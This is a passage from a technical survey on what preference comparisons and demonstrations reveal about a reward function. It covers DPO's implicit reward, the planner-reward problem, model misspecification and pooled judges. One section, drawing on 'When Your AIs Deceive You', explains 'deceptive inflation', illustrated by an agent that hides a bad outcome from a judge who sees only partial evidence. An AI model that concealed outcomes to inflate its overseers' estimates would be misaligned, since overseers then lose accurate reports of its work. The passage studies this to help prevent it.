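The theorem allows the judge to compare trajectories with different starting states. If she compares only trajectories that share a starting state, each starting state can have its own potential. This is the same ambiguity as the separate constant for each prompt. Even exact returns for every trajectory would not determine the division. By Theorem 3.7, they would remove only the constant $k$.

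In the commuter's case, comparisons of whole walks cannot rule out the shaped reward from the previous section, which gives 8 for stepping into the flood and −10 for reaching the office afterwards, but comparisons of shorter clips can. The target reward gives −10 for the wet step and 3 for the dry one, so a judge who sees only those steps will almost never prefer the wet one. Under the shaped reward, she would prefer it 99% of the time.

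Theorem 3.8 takes this to its limit. If a judge with Bradley-Terry noise compares all possible fragments of trajectories, of every length, then $R'$ fits as well as $R$ if and only if

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') \quad \text{for every possible transition.}$$

These comparisons determine the reward exactly, not just up to a constant. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which has no steps and therefore a return of 0, so the log-odds of that comparison are the reward for the step.

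It is hard to see how a judge could be shown an empty clip. If all the clips instead have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same amount to every clip, so comparisons again fail to determine the constant. The constant matters if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose that a walking robot's reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step and that an episode ends when the robot falls. Subtracting 2 from each step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it makes every step's reward negative, so the best policy is to fall immediately. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work. Their theorem also assumes that the judge counts only the rewards inside a clip and ignores what might happen after it.

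### Why a judge who makes mistakes reveals more

Skalse and colleagues show that a judge who never errs reveals less about the reward than a judge with Bradley-Terry noise, because the errorless judge's answers depend only on which return is larger. For example, suppose one judge values the worst, middle and best of three options at 0, 1 and 10, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. If neither errs, they give the same answer when comparing any two of the options.

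| | Returns 0, 1, 10 | Returns 0, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | best, middle, worst | best, middle, worst |
| Middle option, or an even gamble between worst and best (worth 5)? | the gamble | the middle option |
| Probability of preferring middle to worst | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| Probability of preferring best to middle | 0.9999 | 0.73 |

If neither judge makes mistakes, their rankings are identical, and no number of pairwise questions about the three options will tell them apart. If both follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first picks the worst option over the middle one about once in four comparisons and the second about once in 8,000, so the error rates show how much each judge's rewards for those two options differ.

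An agent needs to know the sizes of the differences in reward whenever its actions have uncertain results. The commuter's river path is a gamble between rewards of 12 and −1, worth 9.4 on average, and the road is worth 10, so she should take the road. If the road were worth 9, she would still rank the three walks the same way, but she should take the path.

Skalse and colleagues prove three theorems about judges without noise. Theorem 3.10 covers comparisons of all possible fragments. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant always preserves the order, so $R' = cR$ with $c > 0$ always fits. At most, the data leave open

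$$R' = m(R), \qquad m \text{ increasing}, \quad m(0) = 0,$$

apart from arbitrary values on impossible transitions. How much of this range stays open depends on the environment. If a single choice among the three options ends the episode, all of it does, and the middle option could be worth anything between the other two. At the other extreme is an environment with one state and two actions, worth 1 and $1+\gamma$. Doing the first action twice returns $1 + \gamma$, so the judge reports a tie with doing the second action once. That tie survives only if both rewards grow by the same factor. Sequences of steps can therefore reveal sizes to a judge's observer even without mistakes, given enough convenient coincidences.

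Theorem 3.11 concerns whole trajectories. Here at least the rewards

$$R' = cR + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad c > 0, \quad \Phi(s_0) = k \text{ for every starting state } s_0,$$

fit as well as $R$, along with any values on unreachable transitions. The list isn't complete, and the three-option example shows why, since the middle value can move without any change in the order.

In Theorem 3.12, the judge compares gambles over whole trajectories and always picks the one with the higher expected return. The formula just given, with the unreachable transitions, then describes exactly what the comparisons leave undetermined. The proof uses the classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that preferences over gambles determine a utility function up to its scale and its zero. In the example, each judge chooses between the middle option and a gamble between the best and the worst. The first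 judge switches to the gamble when the probability of the best option reaches 10%, and the second when it reaches 90%. Seven questions, each halving the remaining range, locate the switch to within one percentage point. This method does not need noise in the judge's answers, but it assumes that the judge handles probabilities as the theory prescribes.

### How far this depends on the form of the noise

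The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a difference of 1 in return always produces the same error rate. If the difference is instead multiplied by an unknown factor $b$, the judge's consistency, the data determine only $b$ times each return. For whole trajectories, the noisy judge's comparisons then determine as much as those of the judge of gambles, which also leave the scale unknown.

Less can be inferred from other kinds of noise. A judge who answers wrongly 10% of the time, whatever the options are, prefers the middle option to the worst with probability 0.9 whether it is worth 1 or 9, so an observer can recover only the ranking. An observer might also know that the first judge errs less as the difference in value grows, but not know the formula. If she prefers the middle option to the worst with probability 0.73 and the best to the middle with probability 0.9999, he can conclude that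 the middle option is closer in value to the worst than to the best, and so that she would take the even gamble. He can't tell whether the middle option is worth 1 or 4, so he doesn't know whether she would trade it for a 20% chance of the best option, a gamble worth 2. Even replacing the Gumbel errors behind the Bradley-Terry formula with normal ones moves the middle option from 10% to about 14% of the way from the worst to the best.

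Large differences in return are the most sensitive to a wrong assumption about how many answers are random. Suppose that a learner corrects for 10% random answers, as Christiano and his colleagues did, when the real figure is 12%. It will infer a difference of 0.97 when the true difference is 1, but only about 4.5 when the true difference is 9. Random answers limit how often the better option can be chosen, and near that limit a tiny change in the observed frequency corresponds to a large change in the inferred difference.

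Skalse and colleagues say that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on infinite data. The second condition, infinite data, is just as demanding as the first. The two judges are easy to tell apart, because the first would prefer the middle option to the worst ten times in a row only 4% of the time. But the second judge's difference of 9 is hard to measure. In 1,000 comparisons of middle with worst, the probability that she never picks the worst option is 88%. The data are then most probable if the difference is infinite, so the fit has no finite best value. If she picks the worst option once, the estimate is ln 999, or 6.9, and more such picks lower it further, so 1,000 comparisons can never give an estimate of 9.

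For $n$ comparisons with true probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 510 comparisons if the difference is 1 and about 810,000 if it is 9. If two more options lie 3 and 6 above the lower one, the judge can compare neighbouring options, and about 20,000 comparisons in total estimate the difference of 9 with the same precision. This requires that such options exist and that the judge applies the same scale to every comparison.

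### The reward implicit in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the method from the standard KL-penalized objective. The derivation uses the free constant for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined.

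For one prompt $x$, the objective is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Define a candidate solution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

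Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any difference between two responses to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

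$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2))}}, \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

DPO adjusts the policy directly to maximize the probability of the recorded preferences under this formula. The function $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward.

Suppose the two replies to the professor each have a reference probability of 0.5, the polite one has a reward of 2 and the brusque one a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy then gives the polite reply a probability of 0.88. Its implicit rewards are ln(0.88/0.5), or 0.57, for the polite reply and ln(0.12/0.5), or −1.43, for the brusque one. They still differ by 2, but each is 1.43 lower than the original reward.

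Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also have the same best policy, because the extra term multiplies every numerator in $\pi^*$ and its denominator $Z(x)$ by the same factor. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one implicit reward. The derivation shows that there is at least one. If there were two, belonging to policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and differing by $f(x)$, then $\pi'(y|x) = \pi(y|x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so $f(x)$ must be zero and the two rewards are identical.

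DPO therefore selects the reward in each class for which $Z(x) = 1$. This is a normalisation, like the economists' assumption that they know the reward for one action, and it depends on settings unrelated to the judge. With $\beta = 2$, the same two replies would have implicit rewards of 0.76 and −1.24. A higher implicit reward for a response to one prompt than for a response to another doesn't necessarily mean that the judge would consider the first response better.

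Rafailov and colleagues conclude that their formula loses no generality, which is correct under their assumptions. But the result does not settle the relative rewards of groups of responses to the same prompt that no comparison links. Suppose again that the judge compares polite replies only with polite ones and brusque replies only with brusque ones. The DPO formula uses only the ratio of probabilities within each pair, so a policy that is polite 99% of the time and one that is polite 1% of the time can have the same ratios and fit the comparisons equally well. Their implicit rewards belong to different classes, so the uniqueness result does not determine which policy is learned. That depends on where training starts and how the network generalises.

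### Ambiguous rewards and ambiguous queries

Some papers use "ambiguous" for a different problem. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls a query ambiguous when its two clips are so similar that a person struggles to say which is better. The judge can decline to rank such a pair, and the reward learner then skips it. The method learns to place clips on a map, with clearly different clips far apart and hard-to-rank ones close together. It then favours pairs separated by distances at which judges have often given clear answers. In one test with a simulated judge that skipped hard pairs, a robot arm trained this way succeeded in turning a dial 77.5% of the time, against 57.3% for the best rival method. The gains on other tasks were often smaller.

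A reward can be ambiguous even when every query is easy, because the ambiguity of a query concerns one judge and one pair, while the ambiguity of a reward concerns all the data together. The judge of polite and brusque replies may find each of her comparisons obvious, yet they still don't determine the offset between the two groups. Conversely, if she is torn between two options and picks each half the time, their returns are equal under the Bradley-Terry model, which is a precise answer. Estimating the difference in returns with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons when the options are tied, and more for any other true difference. Choosing clear pairs makes sense when labels are few and the aim is to learn which clips are better, but it is a poor way to learn by how much. If the skipped pairs were the only ones that linked two groups, skipping them also makes the reward more ambiguous.

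A judge may also decline to choose for a reason that no single reward can represent. Drago and colleagues distinguish cases where the request is unclear or the judge is inconsistent from cases where her objectives conflict, such as speed and safety in driving. Suppose drive A scores 8 for speed and 3 for safety, and drive B scores 3 and 8. She can't rank them. Drive C scores 9 and 4, so she prefers it to A, but she can't rank it against B either. If the software makes her choose and she tosses a coin each time she can't rank a pair, C will appear as good as B, and B as good as A. This implies that C and A are equally good, which contradicts her preference for C. If each drive has only one return, no set of returns can fit all three comparisons. Drago and colleagues therefore let judges answer "incomparable" and learn a separate reward for each objective.

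## When it is unknown how choices reflect the reward

So far the observer has known how a person's reward produces their actions or answers, but nobody knows this for real people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Her behaviour fits two explanations. An observer who assumes that she acts on purpose might conclude that she likes losing sleep over deadlines, while one who knows that people underestimate how long things take would conclude that she wanted to finish on time.

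### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that connects reward and behaviour a planner. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $\pi = p(R)$, so it includes both a person's good sense and her biases. The paper assumes that the observer knows the environment and what she does in every state, so further observation would teach him nothing. He still has to split her policy into a planner and a reward.

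The policy puts no limit on the reward. Whatever the reward, some planner produces the observed policy from it, because one possible planner returns that policy regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy. For the commuter who takes the road every day, they are:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the road, 0 for the path |
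| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the road, 0 for the path |
| Ignores the reward and takes the road | 0 for everything |

Every planner $p$ also has an opposite, $-p$, which treats each reward as its negative, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, which means that someone who skilfully pursues $R$ behaves exactly like someone who wants $-R$ but works against it with equal skill.

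An agent acting on her behalf can't hedge its way out of this. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$ be the regret of the agent's policy and $V_R$ the expected return of a policy under $R$. The best policy for $-R$ is the worst one for $R$, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max V_R - \min V_R.$$

The agent therefore loses at least half of the maximum possible amount under one of the two rewards. The commuter's coin toss, for example, loses 0.3 of a possible 0.6 under either reward.

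### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Occam's razor does little to rule out a planner that ignores the reward, even though such a planner looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given a program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, one short instruction applies the planner to the reward to get the policy, and another turns the policy into any of the pairs in the table. Each of those pairs therefore needs a program at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair's. Program length can't separate $R$ from $-R$ either, since changing "highest" to "lowest" in the planner and flipping the signs in the reward hardly changes the length.

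Whether simplicity favours the wrong pairs depends on whether the true pair is much longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but label this a conjecture. A pair that matched our judgements of rationality would have to record how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and sometimes change their minds, so any particular split into planner and reward would contain information that is not in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. If it is false, the true pair is about as short as the others, and simplicity still doesn't single it out.

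Program length depends on the programming language, and in a specially designed language the true pair of planner and reward could be the shortest. The proof therefore assumes a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as negating a reward. This seems fair, since anyone who designed a language around the true pair would already have to know that pair. Counting running time as well as length doesn't single out the true pair, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't help either, because no reward is simpler than one that is always zero.

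Which pair is true matters even if they all predict the same behaviour, because an agent uses the learned reward to choose new actions. If it maximises $R$ when the target reward is $-R$, it does the worst thing possible while still predicting her behaviour perfectly. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the two authors, accepts that in physics, by contrast, theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice.

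### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or when they act sensibly that cannot be learned from behaviour alone. People constantly infer what others want and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The argument therefore leaves reward inference possible, but part of the answer has to come from outside the behaviour.

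Some of the missing information might come from how a person decides. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing, and in this hand those two rewards are exact opposites. Suppose Alice is a program. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. Reading the code shows which reward she has, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest, but brains don't have named variables.

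Shah and colleagues tried two other assumptions. One is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The other is that the observer knows her reward in some tasks, so he can learn her planner from those and apply it to others. Both approaches also assume that she plans the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues concede is a strong assumption.

They tested these ideas on simulated demonstrators in small grid mazes with seven rewarded squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half acted with added noise. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner. An agent then planned optimally with the learned reward. The score is the target reward this agent earned, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over twelve demonstrators.

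| What the learner assumed | Score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Some tasks have known rewards | 89.5% |
| The planner is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Nothing: planner and reward learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

The method in the last row shows the planner-reward problem in practice. It predicted demonstrators' actions in new mazes better than the other methods, getting 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions right, compared with 64% for the next best. Its planner and reward worked well together, but the reward was nearly useless with any other planner.

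For an optimal demonstrator, the network that learned the planner from known rewards scored 86.9%, while an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%. But the exact algorithm's score fell to 8.7% when the same demonstrator acted with noise. Nobody has shown that the successful results would extend to real people, who may plan quite differently in a maze than in a career.

A bias can even make it easier to infer what a person values, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person reveals her preference because she takes the risk and heads for her favourite.

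### Models that are slightly wrong

If a behavioural model is nearly right, one would hope that the learned reward is nearly right too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model are harmless when data are unlimited. The observer learns a reward that would produce the person's policy under the model he assumes, but the person follows a different model. The error is harmless if the learned reward always has the same optimal policies as the target reward or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

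| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Entropy model | No simple description | A wrong entropy weight $\lambda$ only |

The Boltzmann model is therefore robust to careless mistakes, whatever their pattern, but not to procrastination, where a person's most frequent action is not her best one.

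None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. They used a distance between rewards that is 0 if the two rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in reverse. If the assumed discount rate differs from the true one, however slightly, the learned reward can be about 0.5 or more away from the target, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

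The woman in the two rooms shows why. She goes to B with probability 0.8 from either room, $\lambda$ is 1 and her discount rate is 0.9, but the observer believes that it is 0.95. Her behaviour leaves the values of the rooms free. If he picks 0 for A and 40 for B, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives him this reward:

| Move | Learned reward |
|---|---|
| A to A | −1.61 |
| A to B | −0.22 − 0.95 × 40 = −38.22 |
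| B to A | −1.61 + 40 = 38.39 |
| B to B | −0.22 + 40 − 0.95 × 40 = 1.78 |

With a discount rate of 0.95, this reward reproduces her behaviour exactly. With her real rate of 0.9, staying in A forever is worth −1.61/0.1 = −16.1, while moving to B and staying there is worth −38.22 + 0.9 × 17.8 = −22.2. An agent trained at the correct rate would therefore go to A, the room she usually avoids. The potential cancels at 0.95, but at 0.9 it leaves a penalty of 0.05 × 40 = 2 for every entry into B, which outweighs the 1.39 by which she prefers B. If the observer's rate were wrong by only 0.001, a value of 1,400 for B would fit her behaviour equally well and still send the agent to A. An agent trained at the observer's mistaken rate would go to B, so in this example the error does harm only when somebody uses the reward at a different rate.

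Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose an observer knows that the commuter's first step on the river path is worth 0.4 on average, but thinks the path floods one morning in four instead of one in five. A reward of 100 for the dry path and −298.4 for the flooded one fits his beliefs. At the real odds, this reward averages 20.3, so an agent trained on it would take the path every day.

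These results concern guarantees and don't show that a typical small error does much damage. A value of 0 for both rooms would have produced no hidden charge, and a prior that favours small rewards would make 1,400 very unlikely. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under stated conditions, small errors in the human model cause only small errors in the reward, and its simulations with various biases support this. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. Its measure of distance also treats a tiny reward and its negative as close, though they rank policies in opposite orders. The disagreement is largely about whether to rely on the algorithm's rule for choosing among rewards, since a suitable rule keeps small errors small.

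Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the learned reward, for any behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. A woman who goes to B 50.1% of the time and one who goes there 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, and a year of daily records would not be enough to distinguish them. An error can be large by this distance and still do little harm, because the distance does not depend on how strong a preference is. If $\lambda$ is 1, confusing the two women reduces the reward by about 0.004 per step, but it would matter for somebody who is very careless about something important.

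### Judges who rate decisions instead of outcomes

The planner-reward problem also affects comparisons, because a judge who tends to pick the worse option under a reward $-R$ gives the same answers as one who tends to pick the better option under $R$. Even if judges are sincere and competent, it is not obvious what they compare. The usual model assumes they compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of optimal behaviour. At each step, the shortfall is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$. The judge tends to prefer the clip with the smaller total shortfall.

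The two models give different results for the commuter. Taking the road has no shortfall, while taking the path has a shortfall of 10 − 9.4 = 0.6 whether or not it is flooded, because she can't know about any flooding when she chooses.

| Probability of preferring | Judge of returns | Judge of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| the dry path to the road | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| the dry path to the flooded path | nearly 1 | 0.5 |

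Suppose the judge rates decisions but the learner treats her ratings as ratings of returns. It then assigns every river walk, wet or dry, a reward 0.6 lower than the road's. An agent trained on this reward correctly takes the road. The mistake is often harmless while the environment stays the same, because the learned reward $Q^* - V^*$ differs from the target reward only by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. But if a boardwalk ends the flooding, the river path becomes better than the road by 2, while the learned reward still rates it 0.6 lower.

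Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who had learned the rules of a simple delivery game. The experimenters had set the rewards, so they could calculate the return and shortfall of every clip. The shortfall model predicted people's choices better, and the rewards it inferred led to better policies. This is good evidence against assuming that people simply add up rewards, though it comes from one small game. Judging shortfalls also requires knowing what the best behaviour would have been, which is difficult in more complex tasks.

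### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed judges who see only part of each trajectory and answer according to the return they expect given what they saw. A learner that overlooks this learns the judge's estimates instead of the returns. For a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be the average real return, $\hat J(\pi)$ the judge's average estimate, $O(\pi)$ the average overestimate and $U(\pi)$ the average underestimate. Then

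$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + O(\pi) - U(\pi).$$

Training selects the policy with the highest $\hat J$. If that policy is actually worse than the best one, its $O - U$ must be larger than the best policy's, so it causes more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

Suppose the judge sees which way an agent walked to the office and whether its shoes are dry on arrival. If the river path is flooded, the agent can change its shoes after the walk, which lowers the return from −1 to −2. The judge doesn't suspect this and assigns a return of 12 whenever the agent takes the river path and arrives with dry shoes. The trained agent takes the river path every day and changes its shoes when the path is flooded. Its estimated return is 12, but its real average return is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−2) = 9.2, which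 is worse than taking the road.

To illustrate overjustification, suppose the judge sees only the route, and a sign at the agent's door shows whether the path is flooded. The best policy follows the sign and has an expected reward of 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6. The judge doesn't know about the sign, so she values every river walk at 9.4 and every road walk at 10. Because she underrates the agent's river walks, the trained agent always takes the road, and its expected reward is 1.6 lower than the best policy's.

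If the learner knows what the judge sees and how she fills the gaps, it can account for both. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback then sometimes determines the returns up to a constant, but that in other cases some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the learner gets. It remains with the judge who sees only the route, because her answers determine only the sum of 0.8 times the return of a dry walk and 0.2 times the return of a flooded one, not either return separately.

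The learner may also see only part of the state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a system that sees a user's text and clicks but not her goals or beliefs. The system estimates the hidden state step by step, using a learned model of how that state changes, and fits a reward to the estimates. Collecting more comparisons shrinks one part of their bound on the reward error but does not remove the part due to flaws in the learned model.

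Errors in the estimated state could also build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci rule this out if

$$\alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1,$$

where $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the bound on the accumulated error never exceeds twice the bound for a single step. If $\kappa_P$ is also 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1.25 and the guarantee fails. The condition suits hidden states that change quickly, such as a passing mood, better than lasting ones, such as a firm belief.

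### Pooling different people's comparisons

Developers usually fit one reward to the answers of many judges, who may disagree with each other, whereas Drago and colleagues deal with conflicting objectives within one judge. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning combines the judges' answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often judges prefer them to the other options.

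The reason is visible in the Bradley-Terry fit. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of answers that prefer option $i$ to option $j$, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. At the best fit, the predicted wins of each option equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

An option with a higher reward $r_i$ has more predicted wins, so the learned rewards must follow the order of total wins.

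The fitted reward can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of judges rank three replies A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats B 60% of the time, but B always beats C, while A beats C 60% of the time. B's win rates add up to 1.4 and A's to 1.2, so B gets the higher reward. The fitted model predicts that judges choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so 40% of the time. Without reply C in the data, A would have received the higher reward.

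Pooling also loses the strength of preferences. Suppose three quarters of the judges value A 1 unit more than B, one quarter value B 9 units more than A, and all of them choose with Bradley-Terry noise. B is better by 1.5 on average, but A wins 55% of the comparisons, so the learned reward is 0.19 higher for A. Fitting each group separately would recover the differences of 1 and 9, but averaging them assumes that one unit means the same to both groups.

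Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each option instead of a single number, so that a wide spread can indicate hidden disagreement. They report that training chatbots with this method made them less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

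## When the ambiguity does harm, and what reduces it

Two rewards that fit the same data may be interchangeable for one purpose but lead to opposite decisions for another. An observer can ignore most of the ambiguity when only planning the commuter's walk for tomorrow, but not when predicting what she would do after the town builds a boardwalk.

### A test for harmless ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues give a test for telling these cases apart. Let $f(R)$ be the unlimited data that a reward $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be the result that the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if

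$$f(R') = f(R) \ \Longrightarrow\ g(R') = g(R) \quad \text{for all rewards } R \text{ and } R'.$$

The ambiguity tolerance of a use is the set of changes to the reward that leave $g$ unchanged. If a use fails the test, a better algorithm won't help. For example, many algorithms first estimate $Q$ values, which depend only on the average reward of each action. A commuter who hates wading and one who loves it can have the same $Q$ values, so nothing computed from those values can distinguish them.

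For most kinds of data, the ambiguity is harmless when the aim is an optimal policy for the same environment. This is almost trivially true of data from an optimal demonstrator, since her behaviour already is such a policy. Data from a noisy demonstrator leave only potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined, none of which affects how policies rank. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave even less undetermined.

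Even error-free comparisons can fail, because a ranking doesn't show how bad the flooded walk is. If that walk has a learned return of 9 but a target return of −1000, the agent takes the path every day and has a regret of 200.4. In a deterministic environment, the ranking would be enough, because the agent could follow the top-ranked trajectory.

The table extends the test to other uses. Its entries follow from theorems by Skalse and colleagues. They hold if the behavioural model is correct and a new environment contains only transitions the agent could already reach.

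| Unlimited data from | Optimal policy, same environment | Ranking of all policies, same environment | Optimal policy, new transition probabilities | Optimal policy, new discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Noisy demonstrator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Noisy judge of whole trajectories | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy judge of fragments of every length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
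| Judge of whole trajectories who never errs | Only without chance | No | No | No |

The second column matters because real training often stops short of the best policy. If the commuter could also take a bus, her daily walk along the road would show that she prefers the road to both the bus and the path, but not which of those two is worse. An agent that failed to find the best policy might then end up with the worst one. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

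Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, which fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Recommending routes to travellers much like those in the data resembles the uses in the first column of the table, where ambiguity does the least damage. Predicting how they would respond to a new road toll would be harder.

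### When the environment changes

Demonstrations are a poor guide to new transition probabilities, and Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows how poor. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the old and the new transition probabilities. Choose any number $L(s,a)$ for each state and action. The theorem says that some $S'$-redistribution $R_2$ of the target reward, under the old probabilities, satisfies

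$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right] = L(s,a) \quad \text{wherever } \tau_1(s,a) \neq \tau_2(s,a).$$

Demonstrations in the old environment cannot distinguish $R_2$ from the target reward, so the learned average reward could be anything for every action whose consequences have changed.

The proof uses only two linear equations for each state and action. One fixes the average under the old probabilities, and the other sets the average under the new ones to $L$. Two different probability distributions each add up to one, so neither is a multiple of the other, and the equations always have a solution.

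Suppose that drainage work cuts the flooding from one morning in five to one in ten. Let $x$ be the commuter's reward for stepping onto the dry path and $y$ her reward for the flooded one. Her old behaviour fixes $0.8x + 0.2y = 0.4$. If her average reward after the work is $L = 0.9x + 0.1y$, then $x = 2L - 0.4$ and $y = 3.6 - 8L$. Her real rewards, 3 and −10, give $L = 1.7$, and the path is now the better route. But rewards of −200.4 and 803.6 fit her old behaviour equally well and give $L = -100$.

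This extreme result depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If a reward depends only on the present state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute across next states. Skalse and colleagues point out that any problem can be written in this form by adding states, but the observer may have no data about them. The restriction alone also does not make demonstrations safe to transfer, because the state values in the theorem of Cao and colleagues can still be chosen freely.

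A short calculation shows what goes wrong. A reward learned from a noisy demonstrator can differ from the target $R(s,a)$ by $d(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[d(s')]$, where $d$ is any function of the state. In a new environment with discount rate $\gamma'$, the learned reward equals

$$R(s,a) + d(s) - \gamma'\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[d(s')] \;+\; \Big(\gamma'\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[d(s')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[d(s')]\Big).$$

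The part before the bracket has the same optimal policies as $R$ in the new environment. The bracketed part is an error that can favour one action over another, and it is zero if the environment has not changed.

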